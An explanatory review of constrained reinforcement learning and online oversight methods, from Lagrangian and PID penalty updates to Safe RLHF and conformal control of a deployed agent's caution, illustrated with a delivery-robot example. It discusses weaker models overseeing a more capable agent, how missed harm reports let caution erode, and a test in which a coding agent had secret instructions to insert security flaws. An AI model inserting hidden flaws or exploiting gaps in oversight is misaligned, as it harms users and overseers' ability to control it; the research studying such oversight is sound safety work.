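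$$10 - 3\lambda = 6 + 0.5\lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda^* = \frac{4}{3.5} \approx 1.14.$$

Both routes are then worth 6.57. Solving the original problem directly gives the same value. If the robot takes the fast route on a share $q$ of its trips, it earns $6 + 4q$ and has $0.5 + 3.5q$ incidents per 100 trips. It reaches the limit at $q = 1/7$, where it earns $6 + 4/7$, or 6.57.

A price of 1.14 per incident per 100 trips equals 114 per incident, the same break-even figure found by weighing the fast route's earnings against its harm. In effect, an operator who enforces this limit values an incident at 114 units of reward. In this example, any limit between 0.5 and 4 gives the same price and changes only the share of fast trips.

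Training alternates between two updates. With $\theta$ for the numbers that define the policy, and $\eta$ and $K_I$ for the step sizes,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \big(J_R - \lambda J_C\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K_I\,(J_C - B)\big).$$

The first update changes the policy to increase reward minus a penalty on cost. The second raises the penalty weight while the agent is over the cost limit and lowers it while the agent is under it.

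If the price never stops rising, probably no available policy meets the limit. Suppose roadworks push the slow route's rate up to 3 incidents per 100 trips. Both routes then exceed the limit, so no price can bring the policy within it. The developer has to add another action, such as refusing the delivery and staying in the depot. The best policy is then to take the fast route for one request in four and refuse the rest, for an average reward of 2.5 per request. This policy never uses the slow route, because that route earns only 2 units of reward per unit of cost, while the fast route earns 2.5.

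### Why the price and the policy chase each other

The robot always drives fast at a price of 1.13 and always drives slowly at 1.15. At exactly 1.14, it is indifferent between the routes, so the price does not lead it to choose the fast route on one trip in seven.

Suppose the robot adapts fully to each new price, the price starts at zero and $K_I$ is 0.1. The robot drives fast for four rounds, and the price climbs by 0.3 a round to 1.2. The robot then switches to the slow route, and the price falls by 0.05 a round until it drops below 1.14 and the robot switches back. Training soon settles into a cycle of seven rounds, one fast and six slow. The average over the cycle matches the best policy exactly, but the robot doesn't follow that policy in any single round. If each round is a week of 400 trips, the fleet has about 16 incidents in the fast week and 2 in each slow week.

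A developer who stops training and releases the latest policy gets one extreme or the other. One remedy is to keep the policies from the whole cycle and choose one at random for each trip. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead modifies the updates so that the final policy approaches the solution.

Most real agents change gradually, which makes the swings smoother but doesn't remove them. The price keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. By then the price is too high, and cost keeps falling. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this quarter-cycle delay as one known from control engineering. The ordinary update is an integral controller, which reacts to the sum of past errors. A heater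 that worked this way would be hottest just as the room reached the right temperature.

The robot's equations make the problem visible. Let the share of fast trips $q$ drift in the direction that pays, and let the price follow the ordinary rule at speed $a$:

$$\dot{q} = 4 - 3.5\lambda, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = a\,(3.5q - 0.5).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

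$$\ddot{q} = -12.25\,a\,\big(q - \tfrac{1}{7}\big),$$

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. Apart from the bounds at 0 and 1, the share of fast trips swings around one in seven forever. In richer tasks the curvature of reward and cost supplies some friction, but here both are straight lines.

Stooke and colleagues add the friction through the price. If $\lambda$ also responds to how fast the cost is changing, with strength $b$, the equation gains a term $-12.25\,b\,\dot{q}$, and the swings die away. Their full rule, called PID for its proportional, integral and derivative terms, sets the price in round $k$ to

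$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max\big(0,\, J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1}\big)\Big),$$

where $\Delta_k = J_{C,k} - B$ is the current error and $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ is the accumulated one. The last term responds only to rising cost, so it can push the price up before the agent crosses the limit.

In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots seek goals among hazards, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of $K_I$. A much larger $K_I$ also stopped the oscillation, but the price then jumped between extremes and the agent learned less. The controller's tuning also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards for deliveries were 100 and 60 instead of 10 and 6, the right price would be 11.4, and a controller tuned for the old rewards would react ten times too weakly. Stooke and colleagues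 correct for this by rescaling cost's influence on each update to match reward's.

Later comparisons are less favorable to PID. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested 12 methods on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. On HalfCheetah, a running task, PID scored about 2,800 and the ordinary update scored 1,840, with both staying within the limit. On PointGoal, a navigation task, PID scored 6.4 and the ordinary update scored 21.8. The terms that damp the swings need trial-and-error tuning to suit the task.

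### Controllers that react sooner

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows another controller from engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats all unexplained influences on the cost, including noise and the agent's own learning, as a single disturbance. A small running calculation, called an observer, estimates this disturbance from recent costs and prices, and the method sets the next price to offset it.

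The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's present cost and comes down smoothly. For a fleet holding steady at 4 incidents per 100 trips, the target after $t$ rounds is

$$r(t) = 1 + 3\,(1 + \omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}.$$

With $\omega = 0.1$, the target is 3.2 after ten rounds, 2.2 after 20 and 1.1 after 50. Much of the early overshoot comes from using the price to close a large gap at once, which this gradual decline avoids.

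In the best cases, ADRC cut the frequency of violations by 74%, their size by 89% and average cost by 67%. The table gives the percentage of training spent in violation on two simulated driving tasks. PPO, TRPO and TD3 are standard algorithms for updating the policy.

| Task and algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
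| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

Every row except the last shows a real improvement, but even the best run in the table was over the limit for more than a quarter of training. The moving target accounts for a good part of the gain. In a separate test with PPO on RacecarGoal, the full method broke the limit 33% of the time, compared with 65% without the moving target and 79% for PID. Some loss of performance without the moving target is expected, because with a fixed target the formula reduces to PID with particular settings. The benefit lasted beyond training in a swimming task, where the final TRPO policy broke the limit 12% of the time under ADRC and 38% under PID.

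CSPO keeps the slow price unchanged and adds a separate correction whenever the agent is over the limit. The correction depends on how steeply cost responds to a change in the policy. A robot that always drives fast is 3 incidents over the limit, and cost falls by 3.5 for each unit cut from $q$, so the shortest way back to the limit is to cut $q$ by 3/3.5, or 6/7, which leaves the robot driving fast on exactly one trip in seven. With noisy estimates, a full step would often overshoot, so CSPO aims for 30% of it in the navigation tasks and 85% in the running and swimming tasks.

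Belouadah and colleagues report that CSPO's average cost stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, while the ordinary update and PID each exceeded it on four, sometimes by less than 1. CSPO did not always get the highest reward. On HalfCheetah it got about 2,000, compared with 2,800 for PID. It also needs a good estimate of the steepness, which is harder to get when costs are sparse. Delivery incidents are sparse, since even the fast route has none on 96 out of 100 trips.

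### Separate weights for states and for constraints

A single price responds only to the average across streets, so it stops rising once quiet streets offset a dangerous school crossing. Raising it further also slows the robots on streets that were already safe.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each state its own weight, $\lambda(x)$. There are too many states to list, so a neural network computes the weights. Earlier networks of this kind oscillated even more than single weights. Raising the weight at a hazard also raised it in safe places nearby, because the network treats similar states similarly. Once the agent learned to avoid a hazard, the training data contained fewer examples of it, so the network could stop giving it a high weight.

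Their remedy has two parts. An extra penalty on the square of the violation takes effect immediately, while the weights are still catching up. The network then learns by ordinary regression to match a calculated target for each state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho\, F(x)\big),$$

where $F(x)$ is the expected future cost from state $x$ and $\rho$ is the strength of the extra penalty. Over eight simulated tasks this gave the best overall balance of reward and cost among the methods compared, with much smaller swings. The learned weights also made physical sense. As a simulated robot sped up, the weights rose around an obstacle, where it needed more room to brake, and fell inside the obstacle, since it would leave sooner.

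The convergence proof assumes that the reward is concave and the cost convex in the policy, which deep networks don't guarantee. The experiments allowed a small expected cost in each state because a strict limit of zero made the policies too cautious.

Setting several limits at once causes a different problem. If the operator also limits late deliveries, one penalty pushes the robot to slow down and the other pushes it to speed up. Both weights can then rise while the policy hardly changes. Limits on incidents and on near misses push in nearly the same direction, so the combined correction is too strong. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) quotes an earlier judgement that tuning the weights can be "as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

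*LOCU* solves a small problem at each step instead of learning the weights gradually. It first calculates how reward and every cost would respond to a small change in the policy, and ignores limits that such a change could not reach. It groups near-duplicate limits when setting up the problem, but still enforces each one. It then solves for the best step that respects the remaining limits. If the agent is already violating limits, it looks for a step that reduces all the violations together without breaking any limit the agent currently meets.

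In tests with either tight or strongly coupled limits, *LOCU* met every limit and lost about 21% of its reward in both settings. The rival methods frequently violated the limits and lost 26–49% of their reward in one setting and 13–32% in the other. Some rivals kept more reward than *LOCU*, but often by breaking the limits. Lim and Yoo do not guarantee that the method reaches the best policy overall.

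All these methods assume that the costs don't change. If a school opens on the fast route, the usual remedy is to retrain the agent. An agent normally learns where an action leads together with what it costs to be there. Girstl and colleagues separate the two, so that only the second needs relearning when costs change. In a small grid world, their agent adapted within a few interactions. This is promising for street maps that change every month, although real streets are far more complicated than the grid.

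### Violations during training and behind the average

In the seven-round example, the robot drove fast for its first four weeks and caused about 64 incidents, when the limit allowed 16. Developers do this kind of training in a simulator when they can, where the incidents hurt nobody. For example, *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot-control models inside a learned model of the world. How well the limit holds on real streets then depends on how closely the simulator matches them. If the fast route has 3 incidents per 100 trips in the simulator but 4 in reality, training settles on taking the fast route for one trip in five, and the real fleet has 1.2 incidents per 100 trips.

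A policy that meets its safety limit on average can still exceed it in individual runs. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum. Two standard methods, one of them Lagrangian, met the limit on average by prioritizing the task from some starting positions and safety from others. A few of their runs closely resembled those of an agent with no limit. Adding a PID controller to the Lagrangian method made training steadier, but the final policies performed about as well as before because the controller still targeted an average.

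Their alternative gives each run a safety budget $d$ and lets the agent see how much is left. After each step with cost $c_t$, leaving out discounting, the remaining budget is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

While $z_t$ is at least zero, the agent faces the ordinary task. Once the budget is exceeded, it receives a large fixed penalty at every step. An agent with plenty of budget left can take risks that it should avoid when the budget is nearly gone. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the agent in the double-pendulum task, it became too cautious and did much worse.

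In a simpler pendulum task, *Sauté RL* kept every test run within budget with three learning algorithms, while the standard methods all had runs that exceeded it. In Safety Gym, a few runs still went over, and average performance fell somewhat. Limiting tail risk (the average of the worst cases) also left quite a few bad runs. *Sauté RL* aims for safety with probability one, but its tests used 100 runs per policy and five training repeats, too few to rule out rare violations.

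The delivery robot could not meet such a standard on either route. Even the slow route causes incidents, so any budget will eventually run out, and the robot then needs a way to stop. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training, which Sootla and colleagues call a major unsolved problem.

### Language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. One ranking has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. If a user asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer.

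Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had people judge the two separately. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. From these judgements they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, with positive scores for harmful answers and negative scores for harmless ones. Ideally no answer would score above zero. Since that is hard to guarantee, they limited the average instead:

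$$\mathbb{E}[C(y, x)] + d \leq 0,$$

where $C(y,x)$ is the cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. The averaging has an odd consequence. With $d = 0$, five harmless answers at −1 pay for one harmful answer at +5, so a model can earn room for harmful answers by making its harmless ones score even lower.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, in three rounds using this method. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Each round used new human judgements and newly trained reward and cost models, which helped keep the measurements accurate as the policy changed. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original, and adjusting the weight during training balanced the two aims better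 than keeping it fixed.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take in images. Its weight follows

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha_\lambda\, \lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is the average cost above the limit and $\alpha_\lambda$ is a step size. With $\alpha_\lambda = 0.1$ and an excess of 0.5, a weight of 1 grows by 5% in a round and a weight of 4 grows by 22%. A high price therefore reacts strongly, which speeds up correction but also makes overshooting easier.

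*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives up the moving weight in favour of a fixed penalty that applies only above the threshold. The delivery robot shows why this can work. Suppose the developer charges for the average excess over the limit rather than for every incident, so that the robot maximises

$$J_R - \rho \max(0,\, J_C - B).$$

The agent is not penalised until more than one trip in seven is fast. Beyond that point, any $\rho$ above 1.14 makes the penalty for further fast trips outweigh the gain, so the developer needs only a high enough penalty, not an exact one. *SafeDojo* criticises fixed weights because a high enough reward can still outweigh a violation, but that criticism is aimed at a fixed penalty on all cost, not just the excess. A large penalty on the excess has a different weakness. Belouadah and colleagues note that P3O, which relies on one, can amplify errors in the estimated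 gradients.

Some recent work changes what the limit applies to. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to *Safe RLHF*. One requires high confidence in meeting the limit, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs. Either should help prevent five harmless answers from offsetting a harmful one.

A more basic fault can keep the price from affecting the policy at all. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) studies GRPO, a popular training method in which a model writes a group of answers to each prompt and learns from how each one compares with the rest. To make this comparison, GRPO divides scores by their spread within the group. If every cost in a group is multiplied by the same price, the spread changes by the same factor, and the division cancels the price.

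The second problem is bias in the automatic scorer that measures harm. If the budget is 5% and the scorer measures a true harm rate of 4% as 7%, the price keeps rising even though the model is within budget. If it measures 8% as 3%, the price falls to zero and the model stays over budget. *Safety as a Budget* corrects the scores using a few hundred labeled training answers and applies the price after the division. For models that handle both images and text, this cut harmful answers on new prompts from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%, with an improvement in every training repeat.

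The labels describe the model's answers at the time the labels were collected, so a developer who keeps training the model will need to check the correction again. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the trained model unchanged and weighs reward against violations while the model generates its answer. That could let an operator respond to a new limit without retraining.

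## Adjusting a deployed agent's caution after each outcome

An operator can make the delivery robots more careful without retraining them by raising their caution setting after each incident and lowering it slightly after each clean trip. A one-line rule for these adjustments provides a guarantee about the long-run rate of harm. The guarantee holds without a statistical model of the streets or the robot, provided there is a safe fallback and harm is reported honestly. However, it allows more harm than many users would expect.

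### The update rule

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, start from a family of decision rules that run from bold to timid. A number $\lambda$ picks the rule. For a delivery robot, $\lambda$ could be the weight it gives to keeping away from people when it plans a path. In round $t$ the agent acts under the rule for $\lambda_t$, the regulator observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the next setting is

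$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ is the step size. A higher $\lambda$ means more caution. (Lekeufack and colleagues mostly use the opposite sign.)

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by $0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.095$, and a safe step lowers it by $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. It takes 19 safe steps to undo one violation, so $\lambda$ holds steady when one step in 20 is a violation. At the robot operator's target of 1%, undoing one violation takes 99 safe trips.

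The arithmetic is the same as for the penalty weight in training, but the agent's learned preferences don't change, so a correction can take effect on the next trip. Gibbs and Candès introduced this kind of update in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) to widen or narrow a forecaster's range of predictions after each outcome, depending on whether the outcome fell inside it. Lekeufack and colleagues apply it directly to decisions, which lets the agent ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect what it should do. In one of their simulations, a robot crossed a busy plaza among pedestrians whose movements came from drone video. Planners that adjusted their decisions took 16 to 20 seconds, compared with 25 to 27 seconds for a planner that adjusted its predictions, which was slower because one wrong guess about a distant pedestrian could make it stop.

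### Where the guarantee comes from

Add up the first $T$ updates. The intermediate values of $\lambda$ cancel, leaving

$$\lambda_T = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\ell_t - \alpha),$$

and rearranging gives the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta\, T}.$$

This is pure bookkeeping and holds for any sequence of losses. It is also useless if $\lambda$ can keep rising in proportion to $T$, because then the last term never shrinks. The proof therefore needs a ceiling on $\lambda$, which comes from an assumption that enough caution removes all loss. Suppose the agent does no harm whenever $\lambda$ is at or above some level $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. Above that level every update lowers $\lambda$. It can only cross the level from below, in a single step of at most $\eta$, so if it starts no higher than $\lambda_{\text{safe}} + \eta$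 it never exceeds that value. Substituting the ceiling gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell_t \;\leq\; \alpha + \frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

With $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\lambda_{\text{safe}} = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is 16% after 100 steps, 6.1% after 1,000 and 5.11% after 10,000. The bound does not depend on one step resembling the next, so it holds while the agent is still learning, while the streets are changing, and even if an adversary picks every situation.

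Lekeufack and colleagues prove a slightly more general version. A robot can't always swerve at once, so they allow up to $K$ rounds for caution to take effect, which changes the 1 in the bound to $K$. They also let the cautious rule cause some loss, as long as the average loss over any $K$ rounds doesn't exceed the target.

Overman and Bayati use a minimal example to show that the early excess can occur. The agent chooses between a harmless default and a harmful action that it prefers. With the numbers above, and a preference that $\lambda = 1$ just cancels, the agent picks the harmful action 11 times in a row while $\lambda$ rises to 1.045. It then takes the default for 10 rounds as $\lambda$ gradually falls. From then on, it does harm exactly once every 20 rounds. It does harm 15 times in the first 100 rounds, and the bound allows 16.

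A step size of 0.5 would cut the opening run from 11 harms to three. Starting at $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ would reduce the permitted excess to $1/T$, but the operator may not know that level. Larger steps also make the agent alternate between too little and too much caution, as the penalty weight can during training. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that a wide class of constant-step updates can achieve the right average without ever converging.

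### Noisy and late reports

So far the regulator learns each loss exactly and at once. Suppose instead that the reports contain random errors that average out to zero and have a typical size of $\sigma$. Overman and Bayati prove that, with probability $1 - \delta$, this adds at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(1/\delta)}{T}}$$

to the bound. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 3.9 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.2 after 10,000. If the errors can all lean the same way, the extra term can be as large as $\sigma$ itself, and more data doesn't shrink it.

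A delay of up to $D$ rounds adds $D/T$ to the bound. For the robots, if reports arrive a week late, $D$ is 400 trips. After 10,000 trips (about half a year), the extra term is still 4 percentage points, or four times the operator's target. This is a worst case, but it means the guarantee is of little use in the first year.

How much a delay matters also depends on how long old information stays useful. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, propose dividing the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. A week-old traffic report is still useful during three months of roadworks, but not after a football crowd has gone home. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors faded steadily and less well when the process switched between hidden regimes.

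### Several weaker evaluators and a baseline action

The theory leaves open what the family of decision rules should look like. Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, builds one for agents that may be more capable than their overseers. In each situation, the agent lists candidate actions $a$ and gives each a score $U(a)$ for how much it wants to take it. One candidate is always the baseline action $a_0$, such as deferring to a person. Several evaluators, which can be smaller models or simple checks, then score every candidate. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which its scores differ from the baseline's:

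$$\Delta(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| q_i(a) - q_i(a_0) \right|.$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U(a) - \lambda_t \Delta(a)$, choosing the baseline if it ties for highest, and then uses the observed loss to update $\lambda$. The penalty is based on attainable utility preservation, but uses the evaluators' scores instead of the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

A delivery robot with three evaluators might face these options:

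| Action | Agent's score | Evaluators' scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the depot (baseline) | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| Slow route | 6 | 9, 9, 8 | 4 |
| Fast route | 10 | 4, 6, 5 | 15 |

The robot takes the fast route while $\lambda$ is below $4/11$, or about 0.36. It takes the slow route from there up to 1.5 and stays in the depot above that. The evaluators don't have to agree on the best action or understand the robot's plans, as long as their scores change when it departs from the default. Because the penalty uses absolute differences, it also applies to an action that they all consider safer than the baseline.

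The quality of the evaluators determines how high $\lambda$ has to go. Let $B$ be the agent's largest preference for any other action over the baseline, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest penalty on any harmful action. Overman and Bayati show that $\lambda = B/\kappa$ is enough to stop all harm. With $B = 10$ and $\kappa = 4$, that is 2.5. If the evaluators penalize a harmful action by only 0.1, $\lambda$ may have to reach 100, which takes more than a thousand violations at a step size of 0.1. If they score a harmful action exactly like the baseline, raising $\lambda$ cannot stop it. The proof excludes this case by assuming that every departure from the baseline gets some penalty, which is a strong assumption when the agent is more capable than its evaluators.

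### Results in text adventure games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored about five available actions at each step. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as evaluators for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted each action's violations in 13 categories. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations above that minimum, so the loss was zero when every option had the same number of violations.

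The experiments used two games, with ten random seeds per setting and 100 steps per run. Each run started with $\lambda = 0$ and used a step size of 0.1. The table gives averages and the spread across runs.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 ± 8.1 | 0.0% | 250.0 ± 80.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2 ± 1.0% | 39.5 ± 12.9 | 6.1 ± 1.0% | 316.2 ± 60.9 |
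| Target 10% | 10.9 ± 2.7% | 49.0 ± 8.3 | 8.2 ± 1.1% | 332.2 ± 41.6 |
| Target 15% | 12.7 ± 3.4% | 55.5 ± 7.6 | 12.0 ± 3.6% | 343.3 ± 42.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5 ± 8.2% | 54.0 ± 7.3 | 30.0 ± 0.0% | 435.0 ± 0.0 |

The method exceeded the 5% target in both games by about one violation per run. Overman and Bayati attribute this to the short runs, and the theory supports their explanation. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, $\lambda$ peaked at 0.82 on average, and a rise of that size over 100 steps would allow the violation rate to exceed the target by about 8 percentage points. Starting each run with no caution probably contributed too.

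With oversight at the 15% target, the violation rate in *Hero of Kendrickstone* fell by about 40% with no measurable loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, even the loosest target reduced the reward by a fifth.

These figures show that the controller works, but they are weaker evidence about ethics. The agent and the judge of its violations were the same model, so they may share blind spots. The baseline's perfect record follows from the way Overman and Bayati defined the loss. They also picked the baseline using the same violation counts that supplied the loss, and a real operator would rarely have those before the agent acts. The loss is also a count that can exceed 1, which violates an assumption of the theorem.

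In a second experiment, a coding agent had secret instructions to insert security flaws, and the rate of harmful code also stayed close to the chosen targets.

The method was tested against a fixed penalty weight in a small grid world, where the agent had to cross terrain with many animals in summer and few in winter. When both versions harmed animals on about 22.5% of steps, the adjustable one earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one earned 62. In a 70-step winter trial, the fixed version once waited 33 steps in a row, while the adjustable one never waited more than 12. The adjustable version did less harm than the fixed one in a summer trial (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), so its total harm was slightly higher. Its loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many.

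### What a long-run average permits

A target rate permits some harm even when the agent could avoid it entirely. In the example with two actions, the agent could have taken the harmless default every time, but each safe step lowered $\lambda$ until the harmful action ranked first again. In their lay summary, Overman and Bayati give the example of keeping harmful outcomes below 5% and say that the method is guaranteed to converge to the target over time. This guarantee allows a higher rate at the start and roughly one harmful outcome in 20 indefinitely, though some readers will take it as a ceiling that holds from the first day.

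Long periods without incidents can erode the agent's caution. At a 1% target and a step size of 0.1, a thousand clean trips lower $\lambda$ by 1, and it then takes about ten incidents to restore the lost caution. If $\lambda$ falls below zero, the penalty in Calibrated Collective Oversight becomes a bonus for departing from the baseline. Setting a floor of zero on $\lambda$ prevents this reversal and limits how much caution the agent can lose. The upper bound on harm still holds, because the floor can only make the agent more cautious. Overman and Bayati used a floor in the coding experiment, but their general algorithm doesn't include one.

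The average also doesn't determine when the harms occur or who suffers them. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that a correct long-run frequency doesn't ensure reliability at any given time or rule out useless solutions. For example, a robot meets a 5% target if it stays parked for 19 requests and hits something on the twentieth. In the plaza simulation, the robot had to average at least 2 metres from the nearest person. With the smallest step size, it averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone.

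An operator can use a separate $\lambda$ for each district so that safe districts can't offset dangerous ones. Each district then has its own guarantee, but also its own initial run of violations.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, reject long-run averages for contracts that apply from day one, because "averages cannot retire an incident that has already occurred". Their example is a hospital whose medical assistant may fail an automatic check on at most 5% of the answers it releases. They also measure the failure rate over released answers only. If deferrals counted too, an agent that defers nine times in ten could cause harm on half of its remaining actions and still average 5%.

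The method releases nothing at first. It tests 15 confidence cut-offs with the same kind of betting argument that makes repeated monitoring safe, then uses the most permissive one that has passed. With high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays within a margin of the target at every moment. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so after 1,000 answers it is about 3 percentage points, ignoring constants. For the first few dozen answers, the margin is too wide to be useful, and the protection comes mostly from the initial refusal to release anything. The method also needs the checker's verdict on answers it held back. A hospital can get this from an automatic rule, but a robot operator can't get it for a trip the robot didn't make.

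A realised rate close to the target is also poor evidence that the evaluators are good. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) notes that the original proof uses no property of the predictor, so the guarantee holds even for completely random predictions, provided the extreme settings behave as required. Random evaluators could likewise hold harm to the target in Calibrated Collective Oversight, as long as they scored every other action differently from the baseline, but the agent would get less done.

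The evaluators' contribution should therefore appear in the reward. A rough comparison is with an agent that chooses at random at each step, with fixed probabilities, between the baseline's action and its own preferred one. If reward and violations both rise in proportion to how often it picks its own action, this agent would earn about 46 in *Hero of Kendrickstone* at a violation rate of 12.7%, where the real system earned 55.5. At the 5% target, the random agent does about as well as the real system. In *Pendragon Rising*, the real system earns 19 to 32 points more than the random agent at all three targets, though individual runs vary by more than that. The evaluators probably help, but ten runs per setting are too few to tell how much.

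This kind of control is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. With a target of one in a million, the controller learns almost nothing until the first disaster, and at a step size of 0.1 it might reach full caution only after 11. A step size of 1 would reduce that to one or two, which is still too many. Overman and Bayati accept this limitation and recommend their method for controlling long-run rates, alongside separate monitoring of individual actions for extreme risks.

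### When the baseline is unsafe

The guarantee that Lekeufack and colleagues prove depends on a safe fallback existing, which is an assumption about the world, although they describe the guarantee as free of such assumptions. They concede that a safe fallback may not exist and that establishing one takes knowledge of the particular field. Even standing still was not always safe in their plaza simulation. The robot stopped when the comparison planner could find no clear path, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it. Doing nothing is an even worse default for an agent that controls a patient's insulin pump.

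Suppose the operator designates the slow route as the baseline, and roadworks then raise its rate to 3 incidents per 100 trips. At a 1% target, $\lambda$ rises by an average of 0.002 per trip, and the robots soon take the slow route every time. Their incident rate stays at three times the target, while $\lambda$ rises by another 2 over the next 1,000 trips. When the roadworks end and the rate drops back to 0.5 per 100, $\lambda$ takes about 4,000 trips, or ten weeks, to fall by the same amount, and the robots are needlessly cautious throughout. An operator should therefore cap $\lambda$ and treat a steady rise as a warning that the baseline may no longer meet the target.

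Some methods place weaker requirements on the fallback. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from an existing policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it, and allows any baseline whose risk the operator is willing to accept. The slow route, at 0.5 incidents per 100 trips, would qualify, although it doesn't strictly satisfy Lekeufack and colleagues' theorem, which requires the fallback to stay within the target over every window of $K$ rounds, because random incidents will sometimes cluster. The tradeoff is that the guarantee in *Conformal Policy Control* holds on average over situations, so it is less informative about any particular one.

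Overman and Bayati acknowledge that finding a baseline with no loss is hard in some fields, but argue that the choice of baseline may not matter much, since four ways of picking one all gave violation rates within about 1 percentage point of the target. But harmless candidates were always available in that test, so it gives little reassurance about situations where every option is dangerous.

### When losses go unseen

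The update responds to reported losses. If the operator learns of only seven in every nine incidents, the controller holds the reported rate at 1 per 100 trips, while the true rate settles at $9/7$, or about 1.3, per 100 trips. If no reports arrive, $\lambda$ falls after every trip until the robots take as much risk as the system allows.

False reports of harm, by contrast, make the agent more cautious than the target requires. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, prove a bound on the resulting error that includes the difference between the numbers of false and missed reports, divided by the number of rounds. Even when safe and harmful outcomes are misreported at the same rate, false reports outnumber missed ones because safe outcomes are far more common. If a faulty sensor reverses 5% of all reports and the target harm rate is 10%, the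 true rate settles near 5.6%. If it reverses 10%, the controller pushes the agent toward complete caution.

Part of their remedy is to ignore reports that can't be true. If every robot spent the week in the depot, a complaint about a collision that week must be mistaken, and the controller can treat the loss as zero. This keeps $\lambda$ from drifting without limit, but it doesn't reveal incidents that nobody reported.

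Some operators get feedback only on the cases they refer to a person, not on the agent's own decisions. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) shows that a controller can still work if it picks those cases at random. Over $T$ rounds, it refers a share of about $T^{-1/3}$, and its success rate falls short of the target by an amount of the same order. Ignoring constants, both figures are about 4.6% for 10,000 rounds. With immediate and accurate feedback, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

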